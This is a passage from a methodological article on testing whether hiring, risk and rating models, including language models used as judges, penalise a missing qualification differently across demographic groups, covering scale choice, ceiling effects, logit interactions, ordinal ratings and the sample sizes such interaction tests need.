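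| | Improvement in fit (χ²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Matched sample, any arrest | 10.64 | 0.0011 |
| Matched sample, violent arrest | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Full sample, any arrest | 29.42 | < 0.001 |
| Full sample, violent arrest | 4.54 | 0.03 |

Skeem and Lowenkamp counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant, because even trivial differences can be significant in such large samples. They therefore report no difference in slope in the matched sample when the outcome was any arrest, although the p-value was only about 0.0001 above their threshold. The same interaction was significant when they used a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up.

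They were right to also look at the size of the difference. In the full sample, each extra point on the score raised the odds of any arrest by about 4% more for White than for Black offenders. They call this difference small, but it compounds to 48% over ten points, so it could matter when officers compare people with very different scores. In the matched sample, the predicted arrest rates for the two groups were close at every score.

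The evidence of equal prediction is stronger for violent arrests, where the slopes in the matched sample were almost the same. The levels differed slightly. Among people classed as moderate risk, 16% of Black and 14% of White offenders were later arrested for violence, so the tool slightly overestimated risk for White offenders relative to Black offenders.

Equal slopes for the total score can hide unequal slopes for its parts. The items on drugs and alcohol and on social ties predicted any arrest better for White offenders than for Black offenders. One of the social items is being unmarried. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest this may be a weaker sign of social problems among Black offenders because it is more common among them. An audit of penalties would not reveal these differences in prediction, since the tool adds the same points for the same answer regardless of race.

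A tool that predicts equally for both groups can still affect them unequally. In the matched sample, Black offenders scored 7.37 on average and White offenders 6.23, so a cutoff would place more Black offenders under close supervision. About two thirds of this gap came from criminal history. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which uses records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, likewise distinguishes predictive bias from the effects of using a score. Whether an unbiased score harms one group more depends on the decisions people base on it.

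### Whether the recorded outcome is fair

All these tests treat the outcome as the truth. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how often Black people offend. For this reason, Skeem and Lowenkamp rely mainly on arrests for violent crimes, over which police have less discretion than over offences such as drug use. Employers face a similar problem if they judge a hiring score by supervisors' ratings, which may also be biased.

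Employers also see performance only for the people they hire. In the opening example, an employer with a cutoff of 7 hires nobody who lacks the skill, so the performance records contain no information about how much lacking the skill affects performance in either group.

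## How the score's scale can create or hide an interaction

Even in an experiment with perfectly matched applications, penalties can differ between groups only because of how the software reports its scores. An auditor who claims that two groups are penalised equally for a missing skill has to specify whether the penalty is equal in points, as a percentage of the score, or as a change in the odds of a callback. Penalties that are equal on one of these scales are usually unequal on the others.

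### Equal on one scale, unequal on another

Suppose a model adds up a candidate's strengths without any upper limit but reports every total above 10 as 10. A missing skill takes two points off the total in both groups:

| | Underlying score, with and without the skill | Recorded score | Recorded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 11 and 9 | 10 and 9 | 1 |
| Group B | 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 | 2 |

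The recorded penalty is twice as large in group B, so λ is −1. This distortion is called a *ceiling effect* at the top of a scale and a *floor effect* at the bottom, where a candidate with one point left cannot lose two. A cap can also hide a real difference. If the missing skill lowered group A's total from 11 to 8, the recorded penalty would be two points in both groups, although group A had lost three.

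The cap can create an interaction even when every average is below 10, because it applies to individual candidates. Suppose underlying scores average 9.5 with the skill and 7.5 without it in group A, and 8.5 and 6.5 in group B, and are normally distributed in each of these four cells with a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of A's skilled candidates then hit the cap, which lowers their recorded average to 9.3. The recorded penalties are 1.80 points in A and 1.97 in B. With 1,000 candidates in each cell, λ would be −0.17 with a standard error of about 0.06. The auditor would report a significantly heavier penalty for group B, even though the underlying penalty is 2 points in both groups.

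Even when scores have no cap, the size of an interaction can depend on the scale. If lacking the skill lowers scores from 8 to 4 in group A and from 6 to 3 in group B, A loses four points and B loses three, but both lose half. A regression on points gives a λ of +1, while a regression on the logarithm of the score gives zero, because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences.

Measuring callbacks on three reasonable scales can lead to three different conclusions about the interaction. In the next table, lacking the skill halves the odds of a callback in both groups, but employers call group A far more often to begin with.

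| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Callback rate with the skill | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Callback rate without the skill | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| Fall in percentage points | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| Fall relative to the original rate | 33% | 47% |
| Fall in the odds | 50% | 50% |

The penalty is heavier for A in percentage points, heavier for B in relative terms, and the same for both in odds.

Some interactions keep their direction on every scale. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on a benchmark's easy items but only from 57% to 66% on real duplicates. The benchmark gain was larger by 35.6 percentage points, by 1.68 in log odds and by 0.33 in the share of errors removed, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The share of the benchmark gain that failed to carry over to real data still depended on the scale. It was 78.5% in percentage points, 80.3% in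 log odds and 60.0% in the share of errors removed.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, raised this problem for experiments on memory. A test score may rise with the strength of a memory without rising in proportion to it. Any *monotone* rescaling, meaning one that keeps the scores in the same order, could then be as valid as the original scale. Such a rescaling can remove some interactions but not others.

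With four scores, each of the two groups has a range from its score without the skill to its score with it. If neither range lies inside the other, some monotone rescaling makes the two penalties equal, and the interaction is *removable*. For example, taking logarithms removes the interaction when the ranges are 4 to 8 and 3 to 6.

In the opening example, group A's scores run from 6.0 without the skill to 8.0 with it, and group B's run from 5.5 to 8.5. Group B scores higher than A with the skill and lower without it, which is called a *crossover interaction*. No monotone rescaling of these four scores removes it, because a range that lies inside another stays shorter under any such rescaling.

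Hoffmann and colleagues' freelance audit contains both types of interaction. A man with an Arabic name scored slightly less than a European man when both matched the brief, and the gap was wider when neither had a record on the platform. The order stayed the same, so a slightly different scale would make the two men's penalties for having no record equal. When both had too little experience, the man with an Arabic name scored slightly more, which is a crossover. The crossover holds only if both gaps are real, so an auditor should test each gap as well as λ.

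Real scores also vary within each cell, so a monotone rescaling can reverse the order of two cell averages, even though it cannot reverse the order of two single scores. Suppose every skilled candidate in group A has an underlying score of 9, while half of those in group B have 12 and half have 7. Group B has the higher average, 9.5 to 9. Capping scores at 10 lowers B's average to 8.5, below A's, which stays at 9.

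Checking the interaction at every cutoff is safer. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the average score equals the share of candidates with at least 1, plus the share with at least 2, and so on up to 10. λ in points is therefore the sum of ten interactions, one for each cutoff. A monotone rescaling changes the weights in this sum but keeps them all positive. If no two of the ten interactions have opposite signs, no monotone rescaling of the recorded scores can reverse the sign of λ.

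*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) uses these cumulative shares to study how mass shootings affect attitudes to gun control. It points out that an analyst who splits a rating at one threshold learns about only that cutoff. Even the results for all the cutoffs describe only the recorded scores. In the capped example, the cap erases the difference between 10 and 11, so the interaction is zero at nine cutoffs and negative at a score of 9, and the example passes the check.

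### Why a logit coefficient is not a difference in callbacks

Researchers often analyse yes-or-no decisions, such as callbacks and approvals, with a logistic regression, or *logit*, which adds up effects on the log odds and converts the total into a probability. A *probit* does the same with a bell curve in place of log odds. Both convert the total with an S-shaped function F, so the same change in the total changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

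The coefficient on the product of group and mismatch compares penalties on the inner scale. To compare them in probabilities, the auditor has to calculate four predicted probabilities and subtract:

interaction in probabilities = [F(α + θ + δ + λ) − F(α + θ)] − [F(α + δ) − F(α)]

The difference between the groups' penalties in percentage points can be nonzero when λ is zero, as in the callback table. It can even have the opposite sign to λ. If λ in that table were −0.2 instead of zero, group B's callback rate without the skill would be 4.4%. B's penalty would then be heavier than A's in log odds, but B would lose only 5.6 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for A.

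Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction Terms in Logit and Probit Models*, found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. When the regression includes other features, the interaction in probabilities varies by candidate, so the auditor should average it across all candidates. The coefficient is still valid for comparing odds. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review these alternatives and recommend a form of Poisson regression for outcomes that cannot be negative, such as counts. Its interaction coefficient compares proportional changes.

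Unequal residual variance between groups also distorts the coefficients in a logit or probit, whereas in an ordinary fully interacted regression it distorts only the standard errors. An auditor can't infer the units of the underlying score from yes-or-no decisions, so a probit sets the residual standard deviation to 1 and expresses its coefficients in that unit. Suppose a missing skill lowers the underlying score by 1.0 in both groups, but the residual standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. Separate probits give penalties of 1.0 and 0.5, so λ is +0.5 even though the underlying penalties are equal.

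Allison (1999) illustrated this in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* with the promotion of university biochemists. Each published article appeared to help men about twice as much as women. Once the model allowed for different residual variation in the two groups, the difference was no longer significant.

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) deals with the same problem in field experiments on employers. If employers think that the unseen qualities of one group vary more, and they call only exceptional applicants, they will call more of that group even if they value both groups equally on average. Neumark's correction uses the qualifications on the résumés. If a qualification matters equally for both groups, the ratio of its coefficients in the two groups shows how far the residual spreads differ.

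That correction helps to measure the average gap, but it assumes what an audit of penalties is meant to test. An auditor with data on several qualifications can still compare their coefficients across groups, because a difference in spread changes every coefficient by the same proportion. In Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, general skills counted 67% more for women than for the reference candidate, while work experience counted 4% more. A difference in spread alone cannot produce both figures. Predicted probabilities avoid the problem because they do not depend on the units of the underlying score.

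### Ratings that are only ordered labels

A language model's ratings may be only *ordinal*, which means that they have an order but not equal units. An 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 need not represent the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models*, reviewed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert ratings, which are scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as ordinary numbers. In simulations, doing this produced false effects, missed real ones, and sometimes reversed an effect's direction. The same errors affected interactions in factorial designs. Averaging several ratings did not solve the problem, which matters for audits that average repeated runs of a model.

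Language models often avoid parts of the scale, which adds another distortion. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked several models to score drawings of a clock, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The benchmark had about 100 drawings at each level. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4.

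Any rater's errors at the ends of a scale must go towards the middle, since a drawing can't score below 0. But GPT-5 made more errors towards the middle than the best image model trained for the task (34.0% of its ratings against 25.6%). If a hiring model behaved like this, a shortfall that moved a candidate from excellent to good might barely lower the score, while an equal shortfall in the middle of the scale lowered it by a full point. A group with more candidates near the top would then seem to receive lighter penalties.

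The units can also change with the prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges rated correct answers 1.59 points above incorrect ones on a five-point scale. When the prompt included the correct answer, the difference was 3.30 points. If a prompt stretched all score differences by that ratio, both the main penalty and λ would roughly double, so an auditor who compares prompts or models should also report λ as a share of the main penalty.

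Replacing one AI judge with another can change the conclusions too. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, ran its preregistered tests with two judges. One rarely gave a 0, so its average score for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the other. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but 8 of the 24 effects were negative with the first judge and only 1 with the second. The reversals were concentrated in Anthropic's Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, so a judge that rarely gives a 0 would raise those scores the most. *CoMPASS* attributes the reversals to a floor effect, but a floor normally shrinks a difference rather than reversing it, so the judges probably also applied the rubric differently.

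If a judge marks answers pass or fail with the same error rates for every group, its errors shrink all differences by the same factor, so equal penalties stay equal. But even a small difference in error rates can reverse a result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge that is three percentage points worse at recognising good answers from a new system makes a real improvement of 2.0 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

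### Which remedies work?

The best remedy is to choose, before any modelling, test cases whose scores have room to rise or fall. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found compressed scores when AI judges rated reference answers, which were nearly all excellent. Every judge gave lower and more varied scores to real system outputs. Hiring audits that start from a perfect candidate risk the same compression, so they should include middling candidates and report how many scores in each cell are at the top or bottom of the scale.

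An auditor with existing data can check whether the interaction persists away from the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) ran this check on an unexplained fall in judges' ratings. The fall seemed larger for tasks near the ceiling, but tasks further away still showed a drop of 0.227 points (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling did not fully explain it. The auditor should use baseline scores to choose which cases count as away from the ends, because dropping individual candidates who scored 10 would remove different kinds of people from each group.

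A *Tobit* model treats a recorded 10 as "10 or more" and estimates the penalty in the underlying score. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks, used it to check for ceiling effects. In one study, the scenarios barely changed the share of people at the top of the scale for one item (27.4% to 27.6%), and Tobit and ordinary regression gave the same estimate. In another, they raised that share by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger. Tobit estimates how far the scores would have gone beyond the cap, usually by assuming a bell curve with the same spread for everyone. If the spread differs by group, the correction can itself create an interaction.

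For ratings with a few levels, Liddell and Kruschke recommend an *ordered probit*, which estimates where each label begins on an underlying scale instead of assuming equal steps. Unlike a yes-or-no callback, a rating with at least three levels also gives information about each group's spread, if the labels begin at the same points on that scale for both groups. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) presents an estimator designed to make this kind of comparison easier for ordinary users.

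*Rasch models* go further by separating the rater's strictness from the quality of the thing rated and the difficulty of each question. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. Their basic model is:

log odds of choosing a label over the one below = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

In this formula, θₙ is the hatefulness of comment n, not a baseline gap. The other terms are the difficulty of question i (δᵢ), the strictness of rater j (αⱼ) and the threshold for label k (τₖ). The paper fixes θₙ and δᵢ at values estimated from human ratings, then subtracts an interaction term, βⱼₘ, for each combination of a language model and a group that the comments target.

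Of the 126 interaction terms, 82 were significant. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human ratings implied, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. But β measures how strict a model is towards a whole group, so it is closer to a baseline gap than to an unequal penalty. Testing for an unequal penalty would need a further term that multiplies group by mismatch. The results also depend on the human ratings, because an even-handed model would look biased if people judged comments about some groups more leniently.

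The Rasch approach is most useful for checking whether a higher label reliably requires a more hateful comment. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, it did not, because the thresholds came out in the wrong order. The language models still agreed closely with one another on violence, so agreement between raters is not evidence that the steps on their scale are meaningful. It may be necessary to merge neighbouring labels before estimating λ.

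Wider scales reduce rounding, but scores can still bunch near the maximum. In Chupilkin's hiring test, every group averaged above 92 out of 100. Language models also tend to use only a few of the available numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found ratings bunched near the top with frequent ties, and proposes averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9 would then score 8.4. This breaks ties, but scores still can't exceed the scale's maximum.

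A wide scale does not make different models comparable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale, and their average strictness differed by up to 219 points. A constant shift in strictness does not change λ in points unless it pushes scores to the floor or ceiling, but it can change who passes. Calibrating the models against human marks cut the highest share of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10%. Version changes moved scores by up to 133 points, so an audit should score both groups with the same version of a model.

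### When points are the right scale

The recorded points often matter most. If employers see only the reported score, a candidate with an underlying 11 gains nothing over one with a 10, and the recorded penalties affect who gets the job. The model may apply one standard to everybody, with the cap creating the difference in penalties, but the recorded penalties still differ. Percentage points convert directly into money for an interest rate, and for callbacks they give the number of interviews lost per hundred applications. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7, the relevant penalty is the fall in the share of candidates who reach 7, regardless of the change in the average score.

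Log odds or an underlying score suit a different question, whether the model gives a qualification the same weight for each group. An auditor should choose the main scale to fit the question before seeing the results, and report a second scale beside it. Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment shows why both are useful. Lower credit scores reduced approvals more for Black applicants, and this difference was significant in percentage points but not, in the main comparison, in log odds. More Black applicants were denied a loan because of their credit score, but the approvals alone are weak evidence that the model gave the score more weight for them.

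## How much data an interaction test needs

After choosing a scale, the auditor has to decide how many candidates or prompts to score. A study's *power* is the probability that it finds a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. A study sized to detect an average effect usually has too little power to test whether that effect differs between groups. For example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average penalty for a missing skill has only about a 10% chance of detecting a group difference half that size.

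### The variance of λ

As in the earlier example with eight scores, the variance of λ is the sum of the variances of four cell averages. If σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and the cells contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ independent scores:

variance of λ = σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

The precision of the interaction estimate depends most on the smallest cell. If only ten group B candidates lack the skill, the standard error of λ cannot fall below σ/√10, or about 0.32σ, however many other candidates there are.

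Now suppose a share p of the N candidates belongs to group B and a share q of each group has the mismatch. The cells then contain Npq, Np(1−q), N(1−p)q and N(1−p)(1−q) candidates, and the sum simplifies to:

variance of λ = σ² / [N × p(1−p) × q(1−q)]

When p and q are both one half, the interaction's standard error is 4σ/√N. The average penalty across both groups compares one half of all candidates with the other half, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average penalty estimated from the same data.

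The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to pass that point, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is thus 2.8 standard errors, and the sample needed to detect a given λ is:

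N = 7.84 σ² / [λ² × p(1−p) × q(1−q)]

The table shows the total number of candidates needed to detect a λ of 0.5 points when σ is 1 point.

| Share of candidates in group B | Half lack the skill | A tenth lack the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 502 | 1,394 |
| 40% | 523 | 1,452 |
| 30% | 598 | 1,660 |
| 20% | 784 | 2,178 |
| 10% | 1,394 | 3,872 |

Moderate imbalance between groups raises the required sample size only slightly, but a group that makes up a tenth of candidates nearly triples it. If an auditor starts with 100 candidates from each group, adding candidates only from group A can reduce the standard error by at most 29%, because the uncertainty about group B's penalty remains.

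By the same arithmetic, Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback experiment could reveal little about whether a better résumé helped one racial group more than the other. The interaction's standard error was 1.56 percentage points, so its minimum detectable effect was 4.4 points, more than the entire racial gap of 3.2. To detect the observed difference of 1.78 points, they would have needed about 29,000 résumés instead of nearly 5,000.

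### The factor of 16

The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) gives a rule of thumb that assumes the interaction is half as large as the average effect. Because the interaction's standard error is also twice as large, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Power depends on this ratio, which grows with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many observations to detect the interaction with the same power.

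The assumption about size matters as much as the standard error. For two equal groups, the factor is (2 × average penalty / λ)²:

| Penalties in the two groups | Average penalty | Difference | Sample, relative to the average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | the same |
| 1.0 and 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 times |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16 times |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 25 times |

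The last row is the opening example, the Gemini freelance audit. Its penalties for too little experience were about 2.25 and 2.18 points, so the factor is about 3,900. The table shows that interactions are not always hard to detect, but they are when an audit is looking for small departures from equal treatment.

An auditor may instead start from an earlier study of one group, a case Data Colada works through. If the earlier study had 80% power to find a penalty and a second group has no penalty, a new study with the same number of observations per cell has 51% power to detect the difference. If the penalty is 70% smaller in the second group, each cell needs four times as many observations. The new study also has four cells instead of two, so if the original had 100 people, the new one needs 800.

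### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study may still find a significant interaction, but the estimate will probably be much too large. With 10% power, the true effect is 0.7 standard errors from zero, while an estimate has to reach 1.96 to count as significant. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) simulates this case and finds that the significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true effect. About 4% of them have the wrong sign.

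The exaggeration in significant estimates falls as power rises, from a factor of about 2.5 at 17% power to 1.4 at 50% and 1.1 at 80%. In the callback experiment, only a difference of at least 3.1 points could have been significant, so any significant result would have suggested that résumé quality changed the racial gap in callbacks by about as much as the gap itself.

This may be one reason why reported interactions often fail to replicate. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) cite some evidence that interactions replicate less often than other findings, and point out that detecting one takes a surprisingly large sample when an effect is weaker in one group but not reversed.

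### Experiments against field data

Psychologists had long wondered why experiments often found interactions while field studies seldom did. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, showed that the difference is partly due to how the two variables are distributed. The variance of the estimated λ is σ²/(N × V), where V is the part of the product's variance that the two original variables cannot predict. If the two variables are independent, V is the product of their variances. A 0/1 variable has a variance of p(1−p), which gives the earlier formula.

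One set of simulations compared experiments with field studies. Every study had 100 observations, the same true interaction and the same amount of noise. In the experiments, both interacting variables took only the values −1 and +1. In the field studies, both ranged over a nine-point scale between those values, with most observations near the middle. The experiments detected the interaction 74% of the time and the field studies 9%. A field study would have needed about 19 times as many observations to estimate the interaction as precisely as an experiment.

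Real data can be just as inefficient. McClelland and Judd used a survey of 1,646 adolescents to test whether protective factors weakened the link between risks and problem behaviour. The interaction was about as large as the theory allowed, yet it explained only 1% of the remaining variation. An ideal design would have estimated it equally well with 65 people at the extremes.

An audit of two equally large groups needs fewer extra observations than this, because everyone belongs to one group or the other. If only the mismatch varies as it did in the simulated field studies, the audit needs about four times as many observations as an ideal experiment. An experimenter can avoid needing those extra observations by testing only two widely spaced levels of the mismatch, such as one year of experience and five. But with only two levels, the auditor cannot tell whether the penalty is the same for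 each missing year.

### Thirty years of tests on people

Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues (2005), in *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables*, reviewed tests of whether a relationship differed between groups. They covered three leading journals in applied psychology and management from 1969 to 1998, and had enough information to calculate effect sizes for 261 tests. They measured each interaction by f², the variance it explains divided by the variance left unexplained. In the notation used here:

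f² = λ² × p(1−p) × q(1−q) / σ²

The required sample for 80% power is therefore about 7.84/f². An f² of 0.02, which is conventionally considered small, requires about 390 people. The median f² in the review was 0.002, which requires about 3,900. The median was also 0.002 for differences by gender, and it was 0.001 for differences by ethnicity. The median group size was 158 people.

Of the 261 tests, 72% had at least 80% power to detect an f² of 0.02, the conventional "small" effect. Median power to detect an f² of 0.002 was 17%. Whether the studies were large enough therefore depends on whether 0.02 is a realistic target, and their results suggest it is not.

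Aguinis and colleagues think that measurement problems and other flaws probably shrank the observed effects, leading researchers to wrongly discard real interactions. But much of the observed f² of 0.002 could also be noise. An estimated f² can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With two groups of 158 and no interaction, the median estimate would be about 0.0014.

### Errors in the features

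Measurement error reduces power by shrinking the estimate of λ. Suppose half the candidates lack a skill, and the records are wrong for 10% of those who have it and 10% of those who lack it. Then 90% of the candidates recorded as lacking the skill actually lack it, but so do 10% of those recorded as having it. This shrinks every estimated penalty, and the estimate of λ, to 80% of its true size. To make up for this, the auditor needs about 56% more data.

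If the auditor also has to infer group membership, for instance from names, the two sources of error compound. With two equal groups and another 10% of candidates misclassified each way, the estimated λ shrinks to 64% of its true size and the sample has to be 2.4 times as large. Errors that are more common in one group are worse because they shrink that group's estimated penalty more, which can create a false difference that a larger sample does not correct.

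Aguinis and colleagues estimated that perfect measurement of the predictor and the outcome would have raised the median f² only from 0.002 to 0.003. Even that small increase would cut the required sample by a third. Experiments on language models largely avoid measurement error because the auditor writes the mismatch into the profile.

### How precise was the Gemini audit?

The scores in Hoffmann and colleagues' audit had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and their regression explained 90% of the variance. The residual standard deviation was therefore about 1.3 × √0.10 = 0.41 points. Comparing men with Arabic names to men with European names uses two thirds of the 172,800 pairs of profiles and briefs, or 115,200.

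For a feature with two equally common values, the standard error of λ would be 4 × 0.41/√115,200 = 0.005, and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.014 points. Skills and experience had three levels, and each comparison uses only two of them, so the minimum detectable effect rises to 0.017. The smallest interaction reported earlier for Arabic names, 0.019 for distant skills, is just above that.

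Most of the residual variance is systematic, although these calculations treat the residuals as independent random noise. Scores changed between runs for only 2.48% of pairs, and never by more than one point. After averaging the three runs, this run-to-run variation has a standard deviation of at most 0.05 points, so it accounts for less than 2% of the residual variance. The rest arises because a simple sum of penalties does not perfectly describe the model's scoring, and rerunning the same prompts would reproduce it almost unchanged.

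The 0.015 figure is too high for these exact prompts, because random variation between runs would hide only differences smaller than about 0.002 points. It is probably too low for the claim that Gemini treats men with Arabic names differently in general, because that claim extends to names and projects that were not in the experiment. More prompts with the same names and projects would provide little evidence about new ones.

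### Repeated answers are not new evidence

Scores that share a brief, a profile or a name tend to have correlated errors. *Clustering* the standard errors allows for this by treating each set of related scores as a unit. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to judge short descriptions of people, such as tenants or job applicants. Each experiment had between 192 and 1,296 descriptions, and each model judged every description 400 times, giving 76,800 to 518,400 responses per model. The researchers therefore clustered by description. If a model always gave the same answer to the same description, treating its 400 responses as independent would make the standard errors 20 times too small.

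Hoffmann and colleagues clustered by brief, and they had only 16 briefs. Since every profile was paired with every brief, a brief that raised all scores equally would not affect λ. The standard error depends instead on how much λ itself varies between briefs. If λ varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the standard error would be 0.05/√16 = 0.0125 and the minimum detectable effect about 0.035. Estimating that variation from so few briefs adds uncertainty, which raises the minimum detectable effect to nearly 0.04.

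Even this applies only to similar briefs, because all 16 specified the same programming skills for six months at the same daily rate. The variation among them does not show how much λ would change for a different kind of project.

### Names as a sample

Clustering by brief also leaves out the variation between names. An auditor who uses five Arabic names usually wants to draw conclusions about Arabic names in general, so those five are a sample. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) discusses the same problem in psychology, where participants respond to a set of faces or words. Researchers who ignore the variation between faces report effects that may disappear with different faces.

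Adding participants does not guarantee enough power. In one example, the effect is half a standard deviation and the faces account for 30% of the variance. However many people take part, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight faces or about 70% with 32.

To apply this to an audit, let τ be the standard deviation of the penalty across names within a group, and k the number of names per group. With equal groups and half the profiles mismatched:

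variance of λ = 2τ²/k + 16σ²/N

Adding prompts reduces only the term that contains N. If τ is 0.05 points and k is 5, variation between names alone gives a standard error of 0.032, so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below about 0.09 points, however many prompts are added. The table uses the residual standard deviation of 0.41 from the Gemini audit.

| Prompts | Minimum detectable effect, 5 names per group | 40 names per group |
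|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| No limit | 0.089 | 0.031 |

A test with 40 names and 10,000 prompts can detect smaller interactions than a test with five names and any number of prompts. Hoffmann and colleagues do not report how many names they used in each category. If they used five per category and τ were 0.05, even their largest interaction for Arabic names, 0.071, would be too small to detect reliably. With only one name per category, the test could not separate the effect of the group from that of the name.

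The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and names may vary less than that. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. In their hiring ratings, the standard deviation between names was 0.004 of the ratings' standard deviation, or about 0.005 points on a five-point scale. Leaving out any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But the standard deviation between names measures differences in average ratings, whereas τ measures differences in penalties, which could vary more. An auditor should estimate τ in a pilot instead of assuming it is zero.

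Audits differ widely in the number of names they use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses 30, five for each combination of race and gender, and drops each name in turn to check that no single one produces the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten carefully chosen names or faces are often enough, and that researchers should look at the result for each one as well as the average. He reanalyses an experiment in which students chose partners from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%). But about half of the differences for individual partners were significant, and one man's rate fell from 47% to 13%.

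An audit would also benefit from plotting the penalty for each name, which could reveal a name that the model associates with something other than ethnicity. A few names can show that the model responds to those names, but they are a weak basis for estimating how it treats a whole group unless the penalties turn out to be very similar across names.

### What pairing gains

An audit can be much more precise if it scores the same profile under names from both groups, because anything that makes the profile generally strong or weak affects both scores and disappears when the auditor subtracts one from the other. Gao and colleagues used this design with 24,024 pairs of candidates, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used it on a larger scale, scoring each résumé under 40 male and 40 female Indian first names.

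If scores for the same profile under two names have a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1−r) instead of 2σ². The auditor then compares the average difference among profiles with the mismatch with that among profiles without it:

variance of λ = 16σ²(1−r)/N

With a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the required number of scores by 90%. The test in the first row of the earlier table then requires about 51 scores, or 26 pairs, instead of 502 candidates. Language models often react so little to names that the correlation is even higher. The regression must account for the pairs to achieve this reduction, for example by using each pair's difference as the outcome.

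Scoring every profile both with and without the mismatch helps further. Each set of four scores then gives an estimate of λ, and the uncertainty depends on how much those estimates vary across profiles.

Pairing also prevents one group from getting weaker applications by accident. In Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiment on prompt wording, a flaw in the assignment gave the two groups different applications, and those shown with Black names were already weaker under the original wording. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White names under the new wording. When the researchers compared the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by −0.01.

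Pairing does not reduce the uncertainty due to names, because each name belongs to only one group. Judd and colleagues recommend adding to the smaller sample if both contribute similar variation. An audit with 300 profiles and ten names will therefore usually gain more from ten extra names than from ten extra profiles.

### A worked plan

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model penalises a missing skill differently for two groups of names. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the auditor decides that a difference of 0.10 points would matter. A pilot provides rough estimates of how much λ varies between names, job adverts and profiles, and of the remaining variation between prompts. If these sources are independent:

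variance of λ = 2 × (name SD)²/names per group + (advert SD)²/adverts + (profile SD)²/profiles + 16 × (prompt SD)²/prompts

The table compares two designs. In the small one, the model scores every profile under all ten names for every advert, with and without the skill. In the broad one, each combination of profile and advert gets one random name from each group, with and without the skill, so each combination needs four prompts.

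| | Standard deviation in the pilot | Small design | Broad design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names per group | 0.05 | 5 | 20 |
| Job adverts | 0.10 | 16 | 40 |
| Profiles | 0.15 | 20 | 60 |
| Prompts | 0.40 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
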